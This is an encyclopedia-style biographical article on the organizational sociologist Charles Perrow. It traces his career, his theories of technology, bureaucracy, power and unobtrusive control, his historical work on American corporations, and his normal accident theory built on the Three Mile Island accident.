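# Charles Perrow: organizational sociologist and theorist of catastrophic accidents

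## Education, teaching posts and early research

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist of organizations. He is best known for *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which he argued that some technologies, including nuclear power, will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. According to his 2019 obituary in the New Haven Independent, the book had been cited more than 12,000 times. Perrow was 54 when a US government commission asked him to help with its inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Until then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had "never given industrial accidents a thought". By then he had spent more than twenty years studying how hospitals, reformatories and companies operate and who controls them.

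That field is organizational sociology, the study of how formal organizations such as firms, hospitals and agencies are structured, what they do and whom they serve. In the opening article of *Organizations*, a 1968 group of encyclopedia entries by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, Peter Blau wrote that a formal organization must have explicit procedures for coordinating specialized subgroups toward joint objectives. People set up a government bureau or a football team on purpose, whereas a class structure develops without anyone designing it. Blau added that if members simply followed the procedures, there would be nothing to research, since anyone could read the manual. Much of the field studies how people's actual behavior differs from the official procedures.

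### Black Mountain College and Berkeley

Perrow grew up in Tacoma, Washington, where he was a C+ student who worked for an electrical contractor and seemed likely to become an electrician. By his own account, the army drafted him at eighteen during the Second World War, and he served as an infantryman in the 25th Division, first in combat in the Philippines and then in the occupation of Nagoya, Japan. Obituaries instead place him in the ski troops or the paratroopers. In Nagoya, a fellow soldier showed him an item in *Reader's Digest* about an experimental college in North Carolina. After one quarter at the University of Washington, where home economics was the only major with places left, he hitchhiked across the country to apply. The college welcomed his application because the G.I. Bill would pay for his education as a veteran.

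Perrow studied from 1946 to 1948 at Black Mountain College, which had 60 to 80 students, about twenty teachers, no grades and no required courses. The faculty owned the college and governed it through community meetings and a Board of Fellows, on which Perrow came to hold the only student seat. In *Drinking Deep at Black Mountain College* (Perrow, 2013), which he wrote in his eighties, he traces his whole approach to sociology back to his experience there.

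John Wallen, a psychology teacher who had studied with the psychologist Carl Rogers, persuaded the college to try governing itself through small mixed groups. Wallen believed that quarrels over money and rules were superficial, and that if the parties talked together in enough depth, they would learn what each of them really wanted and find common ground. He convinced Perrow. An early trial went well. The Board wanted students to repeat their production of Sartre's play *No Exit* for visiting donors, but the lead actor refused to perform for fund-raising. The group decided to dramatize the making of the production instead, with a single act of the play at the end.

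After some months the method was failing more often than it worked. One faction, around the painter Josef Albers, wanted the arts to dominate and money to be spent on painting fences. The other wanted to keep the social sciences and need-based scholarships, and to buy another piano. At one faculty meeting the second faction won by a single vote. During a recess, while the chairman and some of his supporters were out of the room, Albers reconvened the meeting, took a new vote and won. Nearly half the students and half the faculty left in 1948. Perrow had already decided that Wallen was wrong, because some people at the college wanted their opponents "defeated, humiliated, driven out" rather than a solution.

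Perrow wrote that he became the kind of sociologist who stresses power and interests over culture or common humanity. In his view, people are always tempted to be selfish, but laws and forms of organization can either feed that temptation or draw out concern for others, so a good deal depends on how people design them. He wrote this account more than sixty years after the events and warned readers that his memory was "self-interested and very selective". It fits neatly with his later work, which may make it more believable or may be a sign of hindsight.

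After some time in New York and unsuccessful attempts at fiction, Perrow studied sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, earning a B.A. in 1953, an M.A. in 1955 and a Ph.D. in 1960. Reinhard Bendix supervised his master's thesis and Philip Selznick his doctorate.

Selznick had made his name with a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor region of the South. Its doctrine of "grass-roots" administration called for local people to take an active part. Talking About Organizations' *Institutionalization* recounts that the agency co-opted local groups, bringing them inside to win their support, and that the groups then helped to shape what the agency did, to the benefit of some residents over others. Perrow was blunter in his article for Blau and colleagues. He wrote that the TVA needed political backing for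 publicly owned electric power and won it by channeling help to fairly well-to-do farmers at the expense of needy ones.

An organization is an unreliable tool for pursuing its founders' goals. In his 1948 article *Foundations of the Theory of Organization*, Selznick described any organization as both an economy, meaning a way of using resources, and a structure that adapts to the pressures on it. Its members have their own interests, and outsiders control money and approval it needs. Both can pull it away from its stated goals while its official statements stay much the same. Sociologists had noticed versions of this before. Robert Michels argued in 1911 that leaders of German socialist parties and unions gave up radical aims to protect the organizations they had built. In 1940, Robert Merton described officials who followed rules so strictly that the rules became ends in themselves, which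 he called the displacement of goals.

Perrow accepted the idea of goal displacement but narrowed it. In 1968 he wrote that many standard examples had nothing to do with goals and instead reflected outdated or inefficient rules, or a researcher's unrealistic standards. He added that many organizations would fall into disorder if employees could drop the rules and decide the organization's purpose for themselves. He also doubted that an organization has one true goal from which to drift, citing the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which moved from polio to a range of other diseases. This was a new goal if the original one was to defeat polio, but only a new means if it was to support medical research or keep the foundation's executives in prestigious positions. Perrow sorted goals into six categories by what they concern (society, the public, investors, the organization as a system,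 its product, and the uses of its spare power) and allowed that they might compete, or that an organization might attend to them in turn.

### Who runs a hospital

Perrow's dissertation, *Authority, Goals, and Prestige in a General Hospital* (1960), applied Selznick's concerns to a single institution. Perrow wanted to know who had held authority in the hospital over its history, and whether its aims changed when authority changed hands. To answer this, he had to distinguish the hospital's official goals, which appeared in its public statements, from its "operative" goals, which he could infer from the policies actually in force.

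Perrow found that control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators as medical technology and patients' demands changed. The hospital's operative goals shifted sharply several times, while its official goals changed only gradually. It had concentrated on poor Jewish patients but came to serve middle-class Jews and gentiles. Research grew relative to teaching, and the hospital started programs that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, something it had earlier avoided.

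In 1961 Perrow generalized from the case, arguing that every organization has to raise capital, win acceptance, assemble skills and coordinate its work. Which of these is hardest depends on the organization's technology and stage of growth. The group that can handle the hardest task gains power, and its outlook then limits what the organization will pursue. Trustees have the most power when a hospital needs money and standing, doctors when it needs scarce medical skill, and administrators when it needs many specialties to work together.

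A study of one hospital cannot show that the scheme holds elsewhere. Other writers took up the finding. *The Social Control of Organizations in the Health Care Area* (1976) cites Perrow's 1961 work for the view that administrators' power, particularly in hospitals, had grown while physicians' power had somewhat weakened. But citing the finding does not replicate it, and Blau's complaint about case studies applies here. He argued that they are good at exposing the process inside one organization but bad at establishing which features of organizations go together, because that requires comparing several.

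### Six institutions for delinquents

Perrow's next project compared several juvenile correctional institutions. He was associate director of the study from 1958 to 1962, with funding from the National Institute of Mental Health. The team also included Robert Vinter, Morris Janowitz, Rosemary Sarri, David Street and Mayer Zald. Perrow's curriculum vitae lists the number of institutions as seven, but the main book, Street, Vinter and Perrow's *Organization for Treatment* (1966), reports on six.

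Perrow and his coauthors compared institutions that nominally did the same job but had different goals. They asked whether an institution's goal affected how it was organized, how staff treated inmates, and how inmates saw the staff and themselves. They chose two institutions to represent each of three models and gave them invented names, with initials chosen to suggest the regime.

- **Obedience/conformity.** Dick (discipline) and Mixter (mixed goals) relied on confinement, deprivation and authority.
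- **Re-education/development.** Regis (religious rules) and Bennett (benign) relied on learning and socialization.
- **Treatment.** Milton (milieu therapy, which uses the whole daily setting as treatment) and Inland (individual therapy) set out to change personality.

The researchers interviewed key people, observed daily activities and gave questionnaires to staff and inmates. At the custodial and treatment institutions they collected data twice, and in between they reported their early results to the administrators. Inmates' views of the institution, the staff and themselves differed between institutions as the researchers had predicted. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for inmates' backgrounds. This check was important because the differences could also have arisen from courts sending different sorts of young people to different sorts of institution.

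*An Evaluation of "Organization For Treatment"*, a detailed critique of the methods, praises the range of data and the construction of the questionnaires but finds the analysis too thin to support the conclusions. Perrow and his coauthors ran few significance tests, so a reader often cannot tell whether a difference between institutions exceeds chance. They chose six institutions that were as different as possible, then generalized to all correctional institutions. They measured what inmates wrote on questionnaires but not how they behaved. The evidence on change over time is even weaker. The institution that changed most had received its feedback a few weeks before the second round of questionnaires, while the others had received theirs six months before, so the feedback itself may have influenced the answers. The book gives fair grounds for thinking that goals and inmates' attitudes were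 related in these six institutions, but it does not show how strongly they are related in general.

Schneider (1969), in *A Case Study of a Correctional Institution for Male Juveniles*, returned to an obedience/conformity institution after about five years, when it had a new head and all but one of the staff had left. Its goals were still in the obedience/conformity range, which suggests that an institution's goals can survive a change of staff. But the boys' attitudes had come to resemble those in more treatment-oriented institutions. Schneider attributed this to a slightly softer regime and a younger, more deprived and more uniform group of inmates. If so, the makeup of the population influenced inmates' attitudes more than the original comparison implied.

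Perrow then applied the comparative method to industry, with National Science Foundation grants to study eight corporations (1965–67) and fourteen (1967–68). In the 1970s he researched protest movements, and in 1977 he and Craig Jenkins published a study of farm workers' organizing.

### Posts, colleagues and students

Perrow's *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) gives the following regular appointments.

| Years | University | Position |
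|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | Michigan | Instructor, then assistant professor |
| 1963–66 | Pittsburgh | Assistant, then associate professor |
| 1966–70 | Wisconsin | Associate professor, then professor |
| 1970–81 | State University of New York at Stony Brook | Professor |
| 1981–99 | Yale | Professor; emeritus from 2000 |

He also held visiting posts at the London Graduate School of Business (1972–73), the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in California (1981–82 and 2001) and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton (1995–96). From 2004 he spent winters at Stanford's center for international security. His appointments were mainly in sociology departments, but he also taught in professional schools. "Business students want to know what difference theory makes," he wrote in the author's note to *The Short and Glorious History of Organizational Theory* (1973), and he thought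 the question was good discipline for sociologists. He had published *Complex Organizations*, his critical survey of the field, in 1972.

Perrow liked to argue. Howard Aldrich, an organizational sociologist, first saw him at a Michigan seminar in the mid-1960s, arguing with Aldrich's mentor Albert Reiss, who insisted that forces in an organization's environment explained whatever Perrow was trying to explain. The exchange set Aldrich on the path to an evolutionary theory of organizations, and in *Some Random Memories from My Years with Charle Bryce “Chick” Perrow*, Aldrich (2020) recalls that he and Perrow were "constantly at loggerheads" over it for decades. Perrow objected that the theory neglected power and privilege in capitalist societies. He still supported Aldrich's tenure as an outside reviewer, though a committee member told Aldrich that Perrow had also advised that "Howard ought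 to loosen up a little bit". Aldrich's recollections, written for a memorial service, are affectionate, but they also describe a "ferocity and intensity of expression" that Perrow brought equally to social and political questions and to being told he could not smoke a large Cuban cigar he had just unwrapped in the house.

Several of Perrow's doctoral students became prominent. Walter W. Powell later helped found the present-day institutional theory of organizations, and Aldon Morris wrote a leading account of how the civil rights movement organized itself. Miguel Centeno is known for work on war and the state in Latin America. Mauro Guillén, who studies management and the global economy, co-wrote a 1990 book with Perrow about the response to AIDS.

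## How organizations work and whom they serve

By the mid-1960s Perrow had studied a hospital and several reformatories and was starting on industrial companies, and he wanted one scheme to classify them all. He proposed sorting organizations by the work people do in them. Other sociologists sorted them by their purpose or by who benefited from them, which put every hospital in one class and every factory in another. But a ward that gives each patient the same care may have more in common with an assembly line than with a research clinic.

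### Technology and structure

In "A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations" (1967), Perrow used "technology" to mean whatever people do to change a raw material, with or without machines. The raw material could be steel, a patient or a delinquent boy. He classified work by whether exceptional cases are few or many, and by whether people can resolve them by a known, logical procedure or have to rely on experience and guesswork. These two distinctions give four types of work, and Perrow expected a different organizational structure to suit each.

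| Type of work | Exceptional cases | Known way to solve them | Example | Structure Perrow expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Few | Yes | Bulk steel production | Formal and centralized |
| Engineering | Many | Yes | Heavy machinery built to order | Centralized but flexible |
| Craft | Few | No | Specialty glass | Decentralized |
| Nonroutine | Many | No | Aerospace | Flexible, with several centers of authority |

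The reasoning is that discretion depends on who can know what in advance. In a bulk steel mill, the technical staff can plan production ahead of time, so they hold the power and shop-floor supervisors mostly carry out the plan. In specialty glassmaking, the people close to the furnace know things that nobody can write down, so supervisors need discretion. A maker of custom machinery constantly meets new problems but can solve them by calculation, so the design engineers have discretion and the shop floor has little. In aerospace, neither the technical staff nor the supervisors can settle much beforehand, so both need discretion and have to coordinate by telling each other what has just happened.

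Talking About Organizations' *Comparative Analysis of Organizations* notes that Perrow's two measures became central to later research under the names variability and analyzability. Perrow was interested in how people in the organization perceive their raw material. Staff at a strict reformatory may think all delinquents are alike and respond to the same discipline, while staff at a treatment center see each boy as a puzzle. If the boys are actually the same, "technology" depends partly on beliefs and goals, which makes it harder to argue that technology came first and structure followed.

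Perrow applied the scheme to industry in studies of eight and then fourteen corporations. He came to think it also applied to units within a firm. In 1973 he wrote that a can company might be mostly routine and a plastics division mostly nonroutine, but that each had units of both kinds, so a firm might need rules in production, loose teams in research, and some way of joining the two.

As part of his industrial research, Perrow asked managers in twelve firms whether sales, production, research and development, or finance had the most power. Sales ranked first in every firm but one, where production did, as he reported in a 1970 chapter on departments in industrial firms. Perrow argued that customers decide what a firm can sell and at what price, and that the sales department stands between them and the rest of the firm. This resembles his earlier argument that power in a hospital goes to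 whichever group can handle the hardest task. But sales still ranked first in nearly every firm even though the firms differed in their technology, which suggests that the market mattered more than the type of work. The survey recorded managers' opinions about power, which are weaker evidence than a record of who won actual disputes.

Perrow was not the only researcher to link technology to organizational structure, and studies of the link produced mixed results. The British researcher Joan Woodward had surveyed 100 firms in South Essex and could make no sense of their structures until she grouped them by production method. In 1969 Jerald Hage and Michael Aiken reported that, in sixteen health and welfare agencies, more routine work went with more centralized decisions and more formal rules, much as Perrow would have predicted. In the same year David Hickson, Derek Pugh and Diana Pheysey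 found that the overall structure of British organizations was more closely related to size than to production technology, which mattered mainly for jobs close to the production process. But they had measured machinery and workflow, whereas Perrow had asked about exceptions and how people deal with them. In 1973 Perrow himself called the question "still fairly controversial" and blamed the mixed results largely on differing definitions.

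Research on written rules had similar problems. Adler (1996), in *Two types of bureaucracy*, described studies that started from conflicting premises and reached conflicting findings, and argued that researchers should distinguish rules that help employees do their work from rules that force compliance. By that distinction, two factories with equally thick manuals could feel very different to work in. The modest version of Perrow's claim, that routine work tolerates more bureaucracy than uncertain work, has reasonable support. His four types are more useful for deciding what to ask about an organization than for predicting its exact structure.

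### In defense of bureaucracy

*Complex Organizations: A Critical Essay* (1972) grew out of the same conclusion. If most work is fairly routine, then bureaucracy, meaning organization through written rules, specialized jobs and a chain of command, suits most work. As Perrow recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), the first edition defended bureaucracy against the then-dominant human relations school, which held that organizations work best when leaders are considerate and employees trust one another and share in decisions. The school grew out of the executive Chester Barnard's 1938 account of organizations as cooperative systems and out of studies of informal work groups at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant.

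Perrow started from the German sociologist Max Weber, who wrote about bureaucracy in the early twentieth century. In Perrow's reading, Weber had shown that rules and formal qualifications were the best protection against favoritism, kickbacks and incompetence. Much of what people hate about bureaucracy, such as the boss's nephew getting a job, therefore came from "the sins of failing to follow its principles". Perrow added that managers told researchers they wanted clear lines of authority, and that they were as likely to wish for another rule as to complain of too many. He also reported that bureaucratic organizations could have higher morale than others and could change faster, partly because job security made people more willing to innovate.

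Perrow's objections to the human relations school were partly about evidence. Companies were paying for sensitivity training, in which managers met in groups to talk frankly about how they dealt with each other, and for schemes to make jobs more interesting. Perrow said critical reviews had found no scientific support for the promoters' claims about these methods. He thought firms should try to make work more humane, but he did not think such efforts could fix a badly designed structure or that they gave workers a part in running the company.

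The rest of the objection was political. Human relations writers took an organization's goals as given and assumed that whatever promoted harmony inside it was good for society, though a contented workforce can still make a harmful product. Perrow asked how a firm could promote the psychological health of its members when it had to define health in terms of its own goals. He thought followers of Weber were at least more honest, because they called it manipulation when managers manipulated employees.

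The American Prospect's *Can Business Beat Bureaucracy* (1991) described a movement toward "post-bureaucratic" organization, in which employees share more decisions, work more in groups and answer for results more than for obeying rules. Its supporters could fairly say that this changes an organization's structure, so Perrow's complaint about training sessions does not apply. Perrow even recommended something like it for uncertain work. The remaining disagreement is about how much work is uncertain, and in 1973 Perrow thought a minority of it was.

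### Orders, rules and unobtrusive control

Perrow defended bureaucracy but did not admire the people at the top. He wanted to know how a few of them get thousands of others to do what they want, and he distinguished several methods they use.

The simplest way to control employees is to give them direct orders, but this takes constant supervision and works only if the boss knows what needs doing. Rules and specialized jobs reduce this burden by settling in advance what employees will do in most situations. Perrow was most interested in what he called unobtrusive control, which shapes what employees notice and take for granted, so they need few direct orders.

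Perrow drew on Herbert Simon and James March, who had argued that people have too little time, information and reasoning power to find the best option. Instead, they tend to look in familiar places and take the first acceptable one, which Simon and March called "satisficing". Perrow drew the slightly sinister conclusion that whoever sets the premises of people's decisions can predict what they will decide. A company can move its sales staff from chasing volume to looking after steady accounts by changing the bonus. If it wants talented people to leave sales for engineering, it may have to promote mediocre engineers so that the good salespeople see that engineers now get promoted. The company's vocabulary also shapes decisions by drawing attention to some kinds of information and screening out others.

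In a management journal, Perrow gave the example of a factory whose inspections are failing. He advised managers to find out where authority really lay, look for conflicts between departments, change the rewards and information that people received, and then wait two or three months, rather than order everyone to do better or send them all on a course. Employees would feel that they were making their own decisions, although managers had changed the choices in front of them. Because employees would have no order to refuse, this form of power would be difficult for them to resist.

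The 1979 edition of *Complex Organizations* criticized population ecology, which holds that the environment selects which organizations survive and is closely related to Aldrich's evolutionary theory. By the third edition (1986), power had become the main theme, and Perrow proposed that organizations are tools for those who control them. According to Understanding Society's *Theorizing about organizations* (2019), he defined power as the ability to extract valued outputs from a system in which other people want the same outputs or would rather put their effort into something else. Corporations also use this power on the public, by shaping what consumers want and what everyone considers normal work.

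This view of organizations as tools is hard to reconcile with another part of the same book. Perrow was attracted to the "garbage can" theory of decisions, in which problems, solutions and people come and go, and the organization takes up a new activity without planning to, then describes it as the plan. If goals come about by accident, it is unclear in what sense the organization is anybody's tool. Perrow's answer was that leaders have limited reason too. Understanding Society quotes him as writing that the position of elites "is always insecure", which leaves subordinates some room to resist. He had earlier compared organizations to the sorcerer's apprentice's enchanted broom, which occasionally gets out of hand. The answer is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since any failure by a leader can be attributed to a recalcitrant tool, while success is taken as evidence of power.

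### The quarrel with economists

Perrow disliked economists' explanations of why firms exist. Agency theory, for example, treats the firm as a set of contracts between principals, such as owners, and agents, such as employees, who will shirk if nobody monitors them. Perrow pointed out that the theorists worried a great deal about workers cheating employers but very little about the reverse. He had also believed since Black Mountain that how selfishly people behave depends on how their organization is set up. A theory that assumes selfishness may therefore lead firms to adopt monitoring and individual rewards that encourage it.

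Perrow made a related complaint in a 1981 critique of the business historian Alfred Chandler and the economist Oliver Williamson. Chandler argued that big firms arose because salaried managers could coordinate high-volume production better than markets could. Williamson argued that a firm makes something itself when buying it would involve too much costly bargaining or risk of being cheated. Both thought big firms grew mainly because they were efficient. Perrow replied that a firm may also buy a supplier or a rival to control prices, shut out competitors or weaken its workers. The owners profit in any of these cases, so profit alone does not prove that the firm became more efficient.

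Williamson and his colleague William Ouchi answered in the same volume. They accepted that power could explain some arrangements for a time, but argued that over about ten years efficiency would usually win in profit-making firms. Williamson later complained that power was so poorly defined that it could be used to explain almost anything. That complaint has some force against Perrow's theory of organizations as tools. The ten-year argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on real competition, and Perrow argued that large firms often grow in order to escape competition.

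### Farm workers and their allies

In the 1970s Perrow turned to studying people who had almost no power. "Insurgency of the Powerless" (1977), written with Craig Jenkins, compares two attempts to organize farm workers in the United States. The National Farm Labor Union tried in California in the late 1940s and early 1950s and failed. The United Farm Workers, led by Cesar Chavez, organized strikes and boycotts from 1965 and had won contracts with major grape growers by 1970.

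Farm workers had plenty to be angry about in both periods, so Jenkins and Perrow doubted the older view that people rebel when their discontent becomes intense enough. To see what had changed, they coded entries on farm workers in the annual index of the *New York Times* from 1946 to 1972, recording who had acted and whether the action helped or hurt the workers' cause. They found that outside support made the difference. In the earlier period, the federal government mostly sided with growers, and the union's liberal and labor allies gave too little help for too short a time. By the later 1960s, the government was divided, and unions, churches and liberal groups gave money and backed a consumer boycott of grapes. The boycott was harder for growers to withstand than a strike, because they could hire strikebreakers but could not easily find new customers.

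Relying on a newspaper index may exaggerate the importance of well-connected allies, because they are good at getting into the national news. The two campaigns also differed in other ways. For example, Congress had let the bracero program, which supplied growers with contract workers from Mexico, expire at the end of 1964.

Wells and Villarejo (2004) objected that studies of the California movement tend to attribute its successes and failures to the environment and neglect the workers' own strategy. Marshall Ganz, a former United Farm Workers organizer who became a sociologist, made a similar case by comparing Chavez's group with a rival organizing committee. In the early 1960s, Chavez's group overtook the rival even though the rival had more money and the backing of the national labor federation. Outside support therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It probably explains why the 1960s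 were a better time to organize than the 1940s, and strategy helps explain which group took advantage of the opportunity.

### How large organizations absorbed society

In *A Society of Organizations* (1991), Perrow made his largest claim, that politics, social class, technology and even the family had become "dependent variables", which sociologists should explain by looking first at organizations. In the Spanish edition, *Una sociedad de organizaciones* (1992), he called his approach frankly imperialist and said he hoped scholars in other fields would be just as greedy on behalf of their own.

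His argument was that large organizations had absorbed much of what people used to call society. Families, neighborhoods, small businesses and local churches once provided friends, care in sickness, recreation and support in old age. A large employer may now provide many of these, or small firms that depend on that employer do so. National charities and political parties had likewise turned local groups into branches. Perrow gave three reasons for the change:

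- **Wage dependence.** About 20 percent of Americans depended on wages in 1820, by his estimate, and 80 to 90 percent did by 1950. Someone who could farm, hunt or cut wood could refuse a bad job more easily than someone who had only a wage.
- **Costs pushed onto others.** Large firms left crowding, unemployment and other damage for the weakest parts of society to bear, which made big organizations look more beneficial than they were.
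- **Industrial bureaucracy.** Unobtrusive control made factory discipline seem legitimate, so that workers came to accept it.

The estimate for 1820 makes early America look freer than it was. Perrow says in a note that he leaves out slavery and the many forms of bound labor, but enslaved people made up about 16 percent of the population that year. His broader point about wages is still plausible. Americans at the time called factory work "wage slavery", and early mill owners had trouble finding people willing to do it.

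Perrow also argued that owners first brought workers together in factories to control them, and added machines later to make use of a docile workforce. The economic historian David Landes disputed this order of events in Britain. He argued that although owners may well have wanted control from the start, home workshops were so much cheaper that factories could not compete until they had powered machinery.

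### Textiles, railroads and the law

Perrow tested the argument against history in *Organizing America* (2002), which won the American Sociological Association's Max Weber award in 2003. In 1800 no American worked for an organization with 500 or more employees, but two centuries later more than half of the working population did. Perrow argued that this change was not inevitable and that large corporations succeeded through law and political power, not through efficiency alone.

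Perrow's best evidence came from textiles, an industry organized in two different ways at the same time. The huge New England mills made cheap cloth with technology that hardly changed, and they owned the towns and the water that drove the machines. The industry around Philadelphia was about as large, but it consisted of small family firms that made finer, more expensive fabrics. When one of these firms ran out of orders, Perrow wrote, its workers moved to another nearby and took their ideas with them. Some workers became owners, and some of them later went back to being workers. The towns around Philadelphia also had better streets and technical schools.

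Perrow traced much of the difference to state law. Massachusetts made it easy to accumulate capital, so wealthy Bostonians could build giant mills. Pennsylvania steered money into public services such as transport, which left less for private ventures. Both industries prospered until the end of the century, when foreign competition and cheaper southern labor sent both into decline. The comparison shows that small firms could make textiles profitably for decades, but not that they could have clothed the country as cheaply as the big mills did.

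Perrow argued that American railroads could have developed differently. The early lines were small, regional and mostly public or partly public. Private owners took them over and merged them into a few giant systems, which made most of their money from long-distance hauling and so pulled trade toward national centers. He argued that some regional lines had been safer and more efficient than the large systems that bought them, and that the new owners sometimes neglected their innovations. He also pointed to Britain and France, where governments regulated efficient networks. In the United States, railroad companies bribed legislators for subsidies, and the courts protected corporations.

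Robert Samuelson, an economics columnist, was not persuaded by *Organizing America* when he reviewed it in The Wilson Quarterly. He pointed out that American income per person was only slightly above the European average in 1870 but about 40 percent above it by 1913, the years when big companies took over. He thought New England's cheap cloth was what a mass market needed, and that limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, was valuable because it encouraged people to invest. He also doubted that American politicians could have regulated railroads well, since Perrow's own examples include states trying to reroute tracks to hurt their neighbors.

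Samuelson was right to dispute Perrow's claim that the Supreme Court's *Dartmouth College* decision of 1819 placed chartered corporations above state law. The Court held only that a state could not change a charter after granting it, and states soon began reserving the right to do so in new charters. The income figures are weaker evidence, because the United States also had abundant land and resources. Samuelson himself claimed only that the timing was a striking coincidence.

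According to Books and Ideas, the historian Richard White later stressed disorder and chance in his account of the railroads, where business historians had seen a managerial revolution. This supports Perrow against Chandler, since badly run railroads can hardly have grown large through good management. But it also makes it harder to believe that the men who built them knew what they were doing when they used their power.

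## Three Mile Island and the theory of normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, lost much of its cooling water and more than half of its core melted. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate. Its members included the sociologist Cora Marrett but not Perrow, although some later accounts list him as a member. At the commission's request, the Social Science Research Council asked social scientists to write papers on the human side of the accident, and Perrow, then at Stony Brook, wrote "TMI: A Normal Accident" (1979). Marrett's article *Accident analysis* (Marrett, 1981) appeared in the same issue of the journal *Society* as one by Perrow.

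At the time, according to IEEE Spectrum, people routinely blamed accidents on faulty machines or careless operators, neither of which seemed to concern sociologists. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981), published in *Society*, Perrow argued that the plant's structure made such an accident inevitable, even with good equipment and well-trained staff.

### What happened in the control room

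In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The accident probably began with a faulty valve in the equipment that purifies this second supply, and the supply stopped flowing. Emergency pumps started but could not deliver water because workers had left two valves closed after a routine test. The steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, so the operators had little time to find the problem.

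Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should have, but then it stuck open. An indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed because it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The plant had installed this indicator after an earlier failure of the valve. Operators could also check readings from the drain pipe, but these were unreliable because the valve had been leaking for weeks.

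Cooling water was now escaping through the open valve. A safety system called high-pressure injection automatically pumped more in, but the operators cut it back to about half. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core, so they relied on the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. The water level in it was high and rising, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, because that could damage the plant. But steam forming in the core made the readings misleading, so the system looked too full while the core was running dry. About two hours into the accident, someone new to the control room worked out enough of what was happening to help save the rest of the core.

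In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), Perrow counted four main failures at Three Mile Island. The operators could have handled any one of them easily, and three had happened before, but together they produced a situation that nobody in the control room understood.

### The warnings from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the injection of cooling water, but the reactor was running at only about nine percent of full power, and they found the open valve before it did any damage. Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate, who then wrote a memo proposing that the company warn its other customers not to cut the injection too early.

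Perrow traced the memo's path through the company. Kelley's superior took it up, and it went to the customer service department, which did not reply for months. An engineer finally met the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about it. The manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off, leaving the engineer unsure which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately described much the same danger in a report that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox in 1978.

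The President's Commission treated this as a failure of communication. Perrow thought the manager was closer to the truth when he said that the matter had been a low priority. Plants were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the important ones stood out only afterward. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox also feared that following the new advice would overfill the pressurizer.

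### Operator error or a normal accident

The Commission blamed many people and organizations in its final report, but named the operators' "inappropriate actions" as the major cause and poor training, procedures and design as contributing causes. The NRC's consultants from the Essex Corporation instead traced the operators' mistakes to the equipment, the way it presented information, and the training and procedures.

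Perrow agreed with much of the consultants' view but thought that better training and equipment could only make such accidents less likely. Training covered accidents that the designers had anticipated, usually with one major cause, but several failures could combine in almost limitless ways. He also argued that investigators find operator error too easily. If operators break a rule and everything turns out well, nobody investigates, so breaking a rule counts as an error only when things go badly.

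Perrow's defense of the operators is stronger than his claim that nobody could have prevented this accident. Babcock & Wilcox's engineers had written the right advice, and an indicator showing the valve's real position would have removed much of the confusion. Perrow replied that advice helps only if operators know which kind of accident they are in, and that the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant within months. That is a good reason not to expect one memo to solve everything, but the combination of failures at Three Mile Island was still unusually well known. Perrow later wrote that people at the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. This makes the case a poor match for his purest type of normal accident, in which nobody does anything seriously wrong.

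### From the article to the book

In the 1981 article, Perrow wrote of systems that were "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if the two terms meant the same thing. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he separated the two concepts, and most of the theory follows from that distinction.

Interactive complexity is a property of systems whose parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property, because trouble in one stage can appear somewhere unexpected. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown has effects that people can easily follow. Tight coupling means that a system has little slack or delay, so a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. Perrow placed different kinds of systems on a chart according to these two properties.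 One example from each quarter shows how they combine:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: people can understand a failure but may be unable to stop it | Nuclear plant: failures combine in confusing ways and spread quickly |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: people can see a failure and have time to fix it | University: surprises are common, but there is time to find a substitute or reverse a decision |

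A normal accident, which Perrow also called a system accident, results from the unexpected interaction of several failures. Systems in the upper right of the chart are most vulnerable to it. "Normal" means that the system's structure makes such an accident inevitable, even if it is very rare. Perrow compared it to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. Most accidents are component failure accidents, in which one part fails or several fail in an expected sequence. Perrow thought people could prevent those.

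Adding safety devices does not necessarily solve the problem, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with other parts. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in Michigan's Fermi reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. At Three Mile Island, staff vented radioactive gas because they thought one backup system was too leaky to use.

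In his earlier research on technology, Perrow had matched each type of work with a suitable organizational structure, but he could not find one for the most dangerous systems. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time for discussion and only people at the top can see the whole system. Interactive complexity calls for local control, because the people nearest the equipment have the best chance of understanding a strange combination of small failures. Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that an organization could hardly be centralized and decentralized at once. He found that risky systems usually leaned toward central control, which managers and designers preferred anyway.

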